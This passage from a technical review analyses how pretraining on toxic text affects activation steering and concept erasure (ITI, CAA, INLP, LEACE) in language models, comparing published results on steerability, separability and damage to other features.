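Very low scores may also occur because steering makes the text incoherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that a model's output stops depending on the prompt when the steering is strong enough. In some of their tests, steered models began producing punctuation instead of words, which is useless but not toxic. The 10% model's ToxiGen score of 2.63 comes with a loss of 3.23, which means its typical probability for the correct token is 46% lower than without steering. Some of those completions could be harmless because they are incoherent. Li and colleagues didn't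 score the completions for fluency, so the results for weak steering are the most trustworthy.

### Why the loss rises faster in the 10% model

In the clean model, the loss increases by 0.03, 0.12 and 0.28 at strengths 4, 8 and 12. These increases are almost exactly in the ratio 1:4:9, as expected if the increase is proportional to the square of the strength. In the 10% model, the increases are 0.03, 0.23 and 0.61, a ratio of about 1:8:20.

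This would count against the entanglement account if both models were shifted equally, since a model with smaller overlaps should degrade less from the same shift. But ITI multiplies the strength by σ, so equal strengths can produce different shifts. If outputs vary more along the toxicity direction in the 10% model, each unit of strength moves them further. By the square rule, that model's shift would have to be about 1.4 times as long to explain the gap at medium strength and 1.5 times as long at the strong setting.

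Clearer separation between toxic and benign text increases σ, because the distance between the two groups adds to the overall spread. But if a head's probe accuracy rose from 75% to 85% and the spread within each group stayed the same, σ would grow by only 19%. At the 25% dose, the average gain in accuracy was about one point. For σ to be 40% larger, the selected heads' outputs would also have to vary more within each group. This is possible, but Li and colleagues don't report σ.

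A longer shift also doesn't explain the whole pattern. It should have doubled the damage from weak steering to about 0.06, but the published increase is 0.03, and rounding could account for only about 0.01 of the difference. The damage in the 10% model accelerates somewhere between strengths 4 and 8. Perhaps its most accurate heads are concentrated in a few layers, where their shifts add up and push the residual stream outside its normal range. The published results don't include the positions of the 30 heads.

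#### Toxic words in the test text

Some of the extra loss could be an intended effect. Web pages contain some toxic words, and steering a model away from writing them also makes it worse at predicting them. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the increase in loss from steering depends on how much each token's likelihood differs between texts with and without the target property. A model that distinguishes toxic from benign contexts more sharply should therefore show a larger increase at the same steering strength, even if no benign feature overlaps with toxicity.

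But this can account for very little of the gap. If 1% of the tokens in the test text were toxic, a high estimate for ordinary web pages, and steering made each of them 20 times less likely, the loss would rise by about 0.03. At strong steering, the loss rises by 0.33 more in the 10% model than in the clean model, so nearly all of the extra increase must come from ordinary words.

#### Damage for the same effect

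The entanglement account is about how much damage comes with a given reduction in toxicity, so the fairest test compares the two directly. Measured in log-odds, strong steering reduced toxicity 3.4 times as much in the 10% model as in the clean one on ToxiGen, and 2.2 times as much on RealToxicityPrompts. The damage was only 2.2 times as large in the 10% model. If the overlaps were the same and the shift simply longer, the square rule would make it 12 times as large based on the ToxiGen result, or 5 times based on RealToxicityPrompts.

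By this measure, steering damages the 10% model less for the same reduction in toxicity on both datasets. On RealToxicityPrompts, this advantage barely shows in the final scores because the model's toxicity score starts 15 points higher.

The faster rise in loss therefore doesn't refute the entanglement account, although it fits poorly with the simple version, in which adding toxic text makes steering at any given strength safer. The larger effect doesn't confirm that overlaps shrank, either. The toxicity direction may just have more influence on which words the 10% model produces, in which case a shorter shift would achieve the same result even if every cosine stayed the same.

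To separate these explanations, researchers could steer both models with vectors of equal length. Ong and colleagues' scaling method allows this because its factor depends only on the layer. Random vectors of the same length would provide a baseline for the damage. In LLaMA-7B, Li, Patel and colleagues found that steering at a strength of 20 raised the loss by 0.03 along random directions and by 0.25 along the truthfulness directions. But they too scaled each shift by σ, so the shifts along the truthfulness directions may have been longer.

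### Why about 10% worked best

Li and colleagues also steered models pretrained on other shares of 4chan text and plotted the results for ToxiGen. Without steering, toxicity rose with the toxic share up to 20%. At all three steering strengths, toxicity fell until the share reached 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. They call 10% a sweet spot for models and datasets of the size they tested, and advise developers to find the best share for their own by experiment.

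They then used the 10% model for their main comparison because it had done best on this test, which makes its ToxiGen scores slightly too favourable. But this choice can't explain a gap as large as 36 to 16, and they didn't use RealToxicityPrompts to make it. They tested shares 5 points apart, with two training runs each, so the true minimum could be somewhat above or below 10%.

If toxicity is entangled only because it is rare, adding toxic text should keep reducing the entanglement and making steering easier, with no minimum. There are several possible reasons why steering stops getting easier.

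The simplest is that the starting level keeps rising. On the log-odds scale,

steered toxicity = unsteered toxicity − strength × effect per unit of strength

More toxic text in pretraining raises both a model's unsteered toxicity and the amount by which steering reduces it. If that reduction levels off while unsteered toxicity keeps rising, steered toxicity falls at first and then rises. If this explanation is right, stronger steering should move the minimum to a higher toxic share, because it multiplies the reduction but not the unsteered toxicity. Steps of 5 percentage points in the toxic share are too coarse to rule out such a shift.

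The fixed number of heads could also be responsible. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads in every model. If more heads carry information about toxicity as the toxic share grows, those 30 are a smaller fraction of the relevant heads. A single direction per head may also capture less of the concept if the concept becomes more varied. Li, Patel and colleagues found that a second probe for truthfulness, orthogonal to the first, still did better than chance, so truthfulness occupied more than one direction. Choosing the number of heads separately for each toxic share would test the first explanation.

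Entanglement itself could also increase again, if more 4chan text strengthens the correlation between toxicity and the groups that the forum attacks.

### Methods that don't use a chosen direction

The benefit of toxic pretraining also appears with other ways of reducing toxicity besides ITI. This suggests that the benefit does not depend on the linear directions that ITI uses, which researchers have found with probes.

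Li and colleagues tried a prompt that asks for respectful, unbiased text. This method adds nothing directly to the activations, so it doesn't involve σ. The prompt lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score to 32.12 and the 10% model's to 29.07. On RealToxicityPrompts, it left the clean model's score almost unchanged at 31.00 but lowered the 10% model's from 46.08 to 24.84. Both models had a loss of 2.62, so this comparison avoids the problem of unequal damage.

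They also compared their approach with two methods that keep toxic text in the corpus but label it. During pretraining, each text carries either a toxicity score or a toxic or non-toxic label, and users then prompt the model with the non-toxic label. These models scored 22.02 and 18.99 for toxicity on ToxiGen, and 28.32 and 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. The 10% model with weak steering had lower toxicity on both datasets and a lower loss.

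After direct preference optimisation (DPO), the clean model scored 38.86 on ToxiGen and 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the 10% model scored 27.45 and 13.02. Their losses were almost the same, at 2.71 and 2.73. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO made the 10% model less toxic than medium steering did (13.02 against 14.28), and it raised the loss much less.

Toxic pretraining data helped much less with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. The clean model scored 39.27 on ToxiGen and 28.00 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 37.62 and 25.78 for the 10% model. The 10% model also had a slightly higher loss (2.71 against 2.68), which offsets some of the gain. All the fine-tuned models scored between 37 and 40 on ToxiGen, regardless of how much of their pretraining data was toxic. Fine-tuning may have replaced the forum's style with that of the example responses,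 which wouldn't require a better representation of toxicity. That doesn't explain the DPO results, in which the 10% model became far less toxic than the clean one.

Both methods also gave their lowest scores at a toxic share of 10% or 15%, and higher scores at 20%. Neither selects 30 heads or one direction per head, so ITI's fixed settings can't be the only reason for the minimum. A rising starting level or a growing correlation between toxicity and the groups that 4chan attacks could affect all of these methods.

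DPO may still act on something close to a linear direction inside the model. Li and colleagues note that in GPT-2, where DPO left the toxic vectors in place, Lee, Bai and colleagues could undo DPO's effect by shifting the activations linearly. The DPO results show that developers can benefit from toxic pretraining without finding a toxicity direction, but not whether the trained model relies on one.

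## Whether a separable concept is a steerable one

Li and colleagues assume that a concept is easier to control when a model separates it more clearly. Other researchers have tested this assumption by comparing many concepts within the same model. In multiple-choice tests, steering worked better on concepts that were well separated along the steering direction. But a study of free text found no such relation, and other studies found concepts that probes could detect but steering could not control.

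### The difference of means and d′

Most of these studies use contrastive activation addition (CAA). It starts from n pairs of texts, in which one text shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. CAA subtracts the second activation from the first in each pair and averages the results:

s = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

This steering vector, s, is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. While the model generates text, CAA adds λs to the residual stream at one layer. λ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative λ steers away from the behaviour. Unlike ITI, CAA doesn't require probes or choosing heads.

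The discriminability index d′ measures how well the two groups separate along s. Researchers project every activation onto s and compute

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((v⁺ + v⁻)/2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the averages of the projections in each group and v⁺ and v⁻ are their variances. The index is the gap between the averages relative to the spread within the groups. Here are two invented concepts with the same gap:

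| Concept | Projections of benign texts | Projections of toxic texts | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 0, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Scattered | −3, 1, 5 | 1, 5, 9 | 4 | 1.2 |

With λ = −1, CAA moves every text down by 4. For the compact concept, this moves all the toxic texts from clearly toxic values to clearly benign ones. For the scattered concept, the same shift is too small for the text at 9, which only drops to 5, the average for toxic texts, and unnecessary for the text at 1, which already looked benign and drops to −3.

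### Multiple-choice tests

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) applied CAA to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of questions, each covering one behaviour, such as preferring $10 now to $100 in a week. Each question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. They computed s at layer 13 from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They measured how much steering changed the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities.

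Steering worked on average, but on about a third of the questions it pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Two properties of the activations, d′ and directional agreement, predicted how well a behaviour would respond. Directional agreement is the average cosine between s and the differences for individual pairs.

Joschka Braun's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, shows that this agreement can be weak even for very steerable behaviours. The individual differences were typically about twice as long as s for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour have the same length, their average cosine with s is the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 (an angle of about 60 degrees) for the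 most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the comparison to 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured steerability as the slope of the logit difference against λ, and correlated it with four metrics across all combinations of dataset and layer.

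| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with steerability in the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Squared length of s, divided by the total variance within the two groups | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Mean alignment | Average cosine between s and the individual differences | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | How few random dimensions are enough to separate the groups | 0.47 to 0.76 |
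| Intrinsic dimension | How many dimensions the individual differences occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 |

The signal-to-noise ratio predicted steerability best. Its correlation with steerability across all six models was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the average differences between datasets, so the relation isn't only due to some concepts being easier than others. It also holds across layers and models for the same concept.

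Some of this correlation may come from the length of the steering vector. A longer s moves the activation further for each unit of λ, which makes the slope steeper, and also raises both d′ and the signal-to-noise ratio. Braun's count of questions that moved the wrong way is less affected by length because it ignores the size of the change. That count was lower for behaviours with a high d′ or high directional agreement, so length probably doesn't explain the whole correlation.

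### Why the best probe is not the best steering vector

These metrics differ from probe accuracy because CAA has to use s, while a probe can use whichever direction separates the groups best. In Braun's thesis, two kinds of linear classifier separated the groups with little or no overlap, even for the least steerable behaviours. This is weak evidence of how much the choice of direction matters, because Braun fitted and evaluated each classifier on the same 1,000 activations, which have 4,096 entries each. In that many dimensions, a hyperplane can separate almost any 1,000 points, even if their labels are random.

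Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a better comparison, with held-out texts and three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ + rI)⁻¹ s

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the groups and I is the identity matrix. When r is large, w points along s. When r is small, w turns away from directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons, which usually makes it a better probe. They compared the steering effects of these directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

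For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to s than to the best probe direction in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For sentiment, a direction between the two had a 27–56% stronger effect than s, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched. The experiments didn't include toxicity.

In the earlier two-dimensional example with toxicity and sport, the probe direction w = (0.6, −0.8) separates toxic from benign texts perfectly. Because sport is equally common in both groups, the difference of means is toxicity's own direction, t = (1, 0). Along t, the group averages are 1 apart and the standard deviation within each group is 0.8, so t separates the texts less well (d′ = 1.25). But t is better for steering, because subtracting one unit of it removes the toxicity and leaves the two units of sport intact,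 whereas moving along w increased the sport component.

All the spread along t in this example comes from its overlap with sport, so the spread would be zero if the two directions were at right angles. In general, a feature that varies independently of toxicity adds c² times its variance to the variance along t, where c is the cosine between the two directions. Less entanglement should therefore mean a higher d′ along the difference of means, even when a probe could already separate the classes despite the overlap. Li and colleagues could calculate d′ from the activations they used for their head probes, and it would be a more relevant measure than probe accuracy.

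Bhattarai and Alhanai seem to contradict this. They generated artificial activations by combining a target feature with random amounts of other features, and varied the largest cosine between any two feature directions. The signal-to-noise ratio was almost uncorrelated with this cosine (−0.01) but strongly correlated with how closely s matched the target's true direction (0.91). They concluded that separation predicts steerability because it indicates whether s points in the right direction.

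However, their ratio divides by the variance summed over all dimensions. If the amounts of the other features are uncorrelated, this total does not depend on the angles between the features, so overlap could hardly have changed the ratio. d′ uses only the variance along s, which does depend on those angles. The experiment also had no behaviour to steer, so it did not test whether overlap makes steering worse.

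### Free text and concepts that resist steering

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found no useful relation between a behaviour's separation and how well steering produced it. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and imitations of public figures, and had GPT-4.1 score the free-text responses. The correlation between separation and average trait score was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes correlations as strong as those in the multiple-choice tests.

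The conflict is partly about what "separation" means. Bas and Novak describe their measure in one place as the difference between average activations and in another as a difference in trait scores, but neither version divides by the spread. Such a measure would treat the compact and scattered concepts in the table above as equally separated. Their finding is therefore evidence against the distance between the averages as a predictor, but it doesn't test d′.

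Their steering score also measures the level of the trait in the steered text, not the change that steering caused, so a trait the model already shows would score highly even if steering did nothing. As steering strength increased, trait scores rose and then fell, while coherence kept dropping. At the same multiplier, a longer vector is more likely to push the model past the strength at which trait scores peak, which could hide any benefit of a larger gap.

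A multiple-choice test would miss much of this damage because it uses only the scores of two answers. In free text, each steered token becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can build up. Average coherence was 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that stronger separation might improve their multiple-choice results while making free text less fluent. Li and colleagues scored free text, so the studies with the strongest correlations are the least similar to Li and colleagues' study.

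Bas and Novak's results differed by type of behaviour. Steering scored 91 for personality traits, slightly above the 88 for prompting the same model, but only 51 for public figures, where prompting scored 89. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. Toxicity is probably closer to a disposition, which makes it a relatively promising target for steering.

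Some concepts are hard to steer even though probes can detect them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined language models' failures on medical tasks. Across individual cases, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002. The paper attributes this to entanglement and estimates that 88% of the signal that distinguished the failures was shared with computation the model needed for the task.

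Another possible reason is that the direction has little influence on the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts in five models and measured how well each concept could be read from the activations with the model's own output layer instead of a trained probe. The rank correlation between this measure and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. CAA had no effect where a concept was present but not aligned with the output. This is because the output layer is approximately linear, so adding a vector to the activation changes the token scores by roughly what the output layer computes from that vector alone. If that change is close to zero for the relevant tokens, steering can't make them more or less likely, even if a probe can detect the concept reliably.

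*Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues, 2026) offers an analogy from ProGen2, a model that generates protein sequences. Toxicity here is biological, and the researchers counted a sequence as toxic if a classifier predicted that it was a toxin. Linear probes could detect toxins from ProGen2's activations, even in species absent from the probes' training data. But when the researchers steered all the layers, adding the toxin direction and removing it both reduced the share of toxins. Both also made the sequences less like natural proteins and less likely to fold properly.

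Opposite interventions should have opposite effects, and these did not, so the steering was probably just disrupting the model. When the researchers steered one layer at a time, only the last two layers responded as expected. Steering in both directions would also be a useful check for language models. If steering towards toxicity lowered a model's Perspective score as steering away from it did, the reduction would be weak evidence that steering controls the concept.

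### From comparing concepts to changing the data

Even a strong correlation between separability and steerability across concepts wouldn't show that adding toxic text to the pretraining data makes toxicity easier to steer by separating it better, because concepts also differ in other ways. A behaviour that comes down to one clear-cut choice may be both well separated and easy to steer because it is simple. Separating a complicated behaviour more clearly wouldn't make it simple, so it might not make it easier to steer. Braun's thesis similarly suggests that separation and steerability may both result from a coherent linear representation, and adds that proving causation would require shaping a model's representations during training.

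One of Braun's experiments partly tests whether agreement among the individual differences causes good steering. Braun computed steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples. These additions raised the agreement. With some prompt types, a vector from only 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 for most behaviours. If agreement itself caused good steering, these vectors should have worked better, but they didn't, and no prompt type was consistently best. Vectors from different prompt types also pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, yet the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer with each type.

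This test changed the examples but not the model, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from changing the model's representation. The thesis also evaluated all the vectors with the original prompt format, which puts the new prompts at a slight disadvantage. But the test shows that a property can predict how steerable different concepts are even if raising it for one concept doesn't make that concept more steerable.

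Li and colleagues did change the training data, which makes their experiment closer to the one Braun had in mind. But the change in separability they measured looks too small to explain the change in steering. For two equal-sized, normally distributed groups with the same spread, the best threshold along a direction has an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 75% means a d′ of 1.35, and a gain of 0.9 percentage points raises d′ to 1.41, or by about 4%. Weak steering, by contrast, had four to eight times the effect on the log-odds of toxicity.

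The heads that ITI selects may have improved more than the average head. But even a jump from 75% to 85% accuracy would raise d′ by only about half, to 2.07. Unless steerability rises much faster than d′, something else must account for most of the difference. Alignment with the output could plausibly explain it, since it would give the toxicity direction more influence on the 10% model's choice of words.

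Researchers could measure d′ and output alignment at every share of toxic training data and test which better predicts the effect of steering vectors of equal length. If separability is what matters, models with higher d′ should also be easier to steer than models trained on the same mixture with different random seeds. Li and colleagues' two models per mixture would be too few for a firm answer.

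### Whether toxicity needs more than one direction

Low directional agreement can also mean that a concept has several forms. Suppose that open insults move an activation along (1, 0) and politely worded bigotry moves it along (0, 1). If the toxic examples contain equal numbers of each, s is (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting s from an insult removes only half of the insult component and pushes the bigotry component to −0.5. Subtracting 2s removes the insult component but pushes the bigotry component to −1. Each form has a cosine of only 0.71 with s, so no multiple of s is the correct shift for either.

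Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) designed a method for such cases in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*. They sort the activations for each side of a contrast, such as toxic and non-toxic text, into clusters, and match each cluster with nearby clusters on the other side. Each match gives a steering vector. For a new activation, the method averages these vectors, giving more weight to those from closer clusters. The researchers report that this reduced toxic output more than earlier methods did, without making the text less fluent.

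This suggests, but only indirectly, that a single direction is inadequate for toxicity. The clustering algorithm always returns as many clusters as researchers request, whether or not the concept has distinct forms. Even if toxicity has only one direction, the method could also do better because its shift varies with the context.

Context clearly matters in *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from two existing methods, which steer only when the current activation suggests toxicity, or steer more strongly the more it does, and adds two filters that act on each entry of the activation separately. One filter excludes entries whose values don't reliably differ between toxic and benign text, and the other excludes entries whose current value already looks benign. In Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of completions were toxic without steering. With the same limit on damage to general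 ability, one of the existing methods, DSAS, reduced this to 3.52%, and DSAS with both filters reduced it to 0.48%.

Fereidouni and colleagues credit most of the gain to the second filter, which responds to context, but the separability filter also helped. With CAST, the other existing method, the separability filter alone lowered Gemma's toxicity rate from 3.70% to 2.78%, while the context filter alone lowered it to 3.06%. Separability therefore seems useful for deciding which parts of an activation to steer, even if it doesn't determine how steerable the whole concept is.

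The filters select different entries of the same vector s at each token, so the effective steering direction keeps changing. The result shows that adding a fixed vector everywhere is wasteful, but it doesn't show that toxicity has several directions. A fairer test would vary the strength of a single toxicity direction with the context and compare the results with those from Abdullaev and colleagues' several directions at the same loss.

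## Erasing toxicity from representations

Whereas steering shifts a model's activations away from toxicity, concept erasure transforms them so that a classifier can no longer tell toxic text from benign. If pretraining on toxic text reduces the overlap between toxicity and other features, then the simplest erasure method, which deletes a single direction, should also harm those features less. More careful methods can avoid much of the harm even when directions overlap, but they are less effective at preserving features that occur together with toxicity in the data.

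### Guardedness and equal averages

Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear classifier can use them to predict the concept with a lower loss than a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that this happens exactly when all classes have the same average activation. To linearly guard toxicity, then, toxic and benign texts must have the same average activation.

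Equal averages are enough because a classifier with the score w · x + b has an average score for each class equal to its score for that class's average activation. If the two classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average score. The theorem covers convex losses such as cross-entropy, for which scores that vary within a class do no better than giving every text in the class their average. The classifier would therefore do at least as well by giving every text the same score, which is a constant guess.

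Conversely, if the averages differ by a vector δ, a score that rises slightly along δ always beats the best constant guess, provided the slope is small enough. Toxic texts then score higher on average than benign ones, which lowers the loss in proportion to the slope, while the extra spread in scores raises the loss only in proportion to the slope's square.

The guarantee applies to the loss, not to accuracy. If three toxic texts score 1, 1 and −2 and three benign texts all score 0, both groups average 0, but a threshold of 0.5 still classifies five of the six correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the guarantee holds for the data used to fit the transformation, but not necessarily for new data.

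### Removing one probe after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method behind the BERT experiments of Elazar and colleagues. It trains a linear probe, scales its weights w to length 1, and removes that direction from every activation:

x′ = x − (w · x)w

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe to predict a concept, projects the representations onto the probe's nullspace, and repeats with a new probe until no probe beats guessing the most common class. Each probe minimises its own classification loss, and each projection is the smallest change that makes that probe useless. But INLP doesn't minimise the total change over all rounds, and for a concept with two classes, every round removes one dimension.

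Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, using words associated with men or women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so the vectors still held much of the gender information in nonlinear form.

The earlier example with toxicity and sport shows why INLP can take many rounds. Toxicity has the direction t = (1, 0), sport has s = (0.8, 0.6), and the four kinds of text are equally common. The table shows the activations for each kind of text after one round of INLP, after removing t itself, and after LEACE, a method explained below.

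| Text | Original | One round of INLP | Removing t | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, not sport | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Benign, sport | (1.6, 1.2) | (1.6, 1.2) | (0, 1.2) | (2.1, 1.2) |
| Toxic, not sport | (1, 0) | (0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Toxic, sport | (2.6, 1.2) | (2.24, 1.68) | (0, 1.2) | (2.1, 1.2) |

INLP first removes the probe direction, w = (0.6, −0.8). All four texts then lie on the line along s, but the toxic ones are still 0.8 units further along it on average, and a new probe can classify three of the four correctly. A second round removes the only remaining dimension, which also removes all information about sport. INLP takes two rounds even though toxicity has only one direction, so the number of rounds can exceed the number of dimensions a concept occupies.

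Removing t, the difference between the class averages, achieves guardedness in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on gender in word vectors. One projection guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. But removing t also reduces the sport text in the table from (1.6, 1.2) to (0, 1.2).

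### The smallest change that achieves guardedness

Belrose and colleagues looked for the transformation r that makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), minimises the average squared distance between r(x) and x. The solution is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all activations. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the rescaled difference between the classes, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Belrose and colleagues proved that the same solution is optimal for every distance defined by an inner product, not just the ordinary one.

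For a concept with two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [u · (x − μ) / (u · δ)] δ, with u = Σ⁻¹δ

LEACE therefore moves each activation along δ, the difference of means. It uses u to set the distance, and u is also the best linear probe direction when both classes have normally distributed activations with the same covariance. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting a concept is seldom the best one for changing it.

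In the example, u is parallel to w, so sport doesn't affect the measurement of toxicity. LEACE leaves every text with half a unit of toxicity, and the sport texts keep both of their units of sport, even though the cosine between the two directions is 0.8. The average squared change is 0.25, compared with 0.89 for removing t and then restoring the overall average.

The minimum change also depends on separability. Let D be the discriminability index d′ along the best probe direction, and p the share of toxic texts in the fitting data. The formula above then gives an average squared change of

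|δ|² × [1/D² + p(1 − p)]

With equal classes and normally distributed activations, erasure causes a mean squared change of 0.80|δ|² when probe accuracy is 75% and 0.48|δ|² when it is 85%, where δ is the difference between the class means. For a gap of the same size, erasing a more separable concept therefore changes the activations less. The average accuracy gain of 0.9 percentage points that Li and colleagues measured would lower the coefficient only from 0.80 to 0.76. If toxic pretraining also widens the gap between the classes, the total change could still increase.

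Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP by erasing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common class. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, and for toxicity, which has two classes, it would remove only one at each place it is applied.

### What overlap should cost

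The simplest erasure method removes t without adjusting for other features. It turns the direction of another feature s, with cosine c = s · t, into

s′ = s − ct

The squared length of s′ is 1 − c², so the projection removes a share c² of the other feature's squared length. This share is 64% at a cosine of 0.8, which is about the average in the Markov-chain transformer of Li and colleagues, and 18% at 0.43, their theoretical minimum for that transformer. By this calculation, erasure removes much less of the other feature when entanglement is lower.

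In a full-size model, the effect is probably far smaller. Two random directions in a 64-dimensional attention head typically have a cosine of about 0.13, so erasing one removes less than 2% of the other's squared length. In a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, the loss is about 0.1%. The effect would be large only for features that overlap with toxicity much more than random directions do.

Toxic pretraining could also make erasure more expensive, if it spreads toxicity over more dimensions. When a method removes several directions at right angles to each other, the losses add up:

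share removed = c₁² + c₂² + … + cₖ²

Erasing four directions, each with a cosine of 0.43 with sport, removes 74% of sport's squared length, more than the 64% removed by erasing one direction with a cosine of 0.8. In that case, the lower overlap per direction would not make up for the extra directions.

A model that sees more toxic text may well learn more kinds of toxicity. Suppose that insults move an activation along (1, 0) and polite bigotry along (0, 1), and that both are equally common. Projecting out their average direction leaves insults at (0.5, −0.5) and bigotry at (−0.5, 0.5). The toxic average now equals the benign one, so a linear probe for toxicity as a whole can't achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction. A probe trained to detect only insults would still work, and preventing that would require removing a second dimension.

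Toxicity could also spread over more attention heads. Li and colleagues found more heads with unusually accurate toxicity probes after pretraining on toxic data. Erasing toxicity from each head separately would then take more edits, though one edit to the residual stream could cover all the heads that had already written to it.

LEACE can avoid the squared-cosine damage only if some direction measures toxicity without picking up the other features. Two dimensions were enough in the example because it had only two features. In superposition, no direction is orthogonal to all the other features, so any measurement of toxicity picks up some interference. This interference lowers D, which increases the minimum change. Entanglement should therefore still matter for LEACE, but less than for plain projection.

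Experiments by Belrose and colleagues on larger language models suggest that this difference between methods can be large. The researchers erased part-of-speech information at every layer, fitting each layer's transformation after applying those for earlier layers. They compared LEACE with SAL, a similar method that has no bias term and doesn't adjust for correlations between features. In LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69.

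Both methods erased the same concept from the same model, so the extra 1.51 bits with SAL are probably damage to other features. LEACE can also do great damage. In Pythia-12B, it raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits of a predictor that uses only the overall frequency of each token. Parts of speech matter for predicting almost every word, so erasing toxicity should raise the loss less. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech.

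### When other features are correlated with toxicity

Probe-based erasure can damage other features even when their directions don't overlap with the concept's. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) considered an ideal case in which the concept has its own dimensions, which predict it perfectly. They proved that a probe trained to maximise its margin (the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples) will still use another feature if that feature helps separate those examples. INLP then removes part of the other feature along with the concept.

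Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so erasing it should have left their accuracy unchanged. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences from the MultiNLI dataset, and the concept to erase was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced this classifier to random guessing at every correlation they tested between negation and contradiction except zero. On two Twitter datasets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

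Stopping earlier didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset where the concept and the main label agreed 80% of the time, Kumar and colleagues stopped INLP when the classifier's accuracy began to drop. By then, INLP had mixed the two features, and changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predictions by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

These results also weaken Elazar and colleagues' evidence that BERT relies on part-of-speech information, because INLP may have removed other information that BERT uses. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with LEACE, one layer at a time, erasure had only mild effects up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. With INLP, the effect had peaked at layer 6.

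Using INLP to erase toxicity could also remove information about minority groups if toxic training examples mention them more often than benign ones do.

LEACE doesn't use a trained probe, but correlation limits it too. In the earlier example, 60% of toxic texts and 10% of benign ones mention a certain group, and each mention adds a vector g to the activation. These mentions add 0.6g to the toxic average and 0.1g to the benign one. LEACE makes the two averages equal. If g survives, toxic texts must therefore average 0.5g lower than benign texts that match them on whether they mention the group. Given whether a text mentions the group, a classifier can use this difference to detect toxicity.

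He and colleagues proved a general version of this result and called the remaining information conditional leakage. When a concept and a useful label are correlated, no transformation can guard the concept both overall and within each value of the label while keeping a linear signal for the label. They tested LEACE on image embeddings from four vision models, with 85 pairs of attributes of people in photographs. Conditional leakage remained in all four models, and the gap between the overall and conditional tests grew with the correlation.

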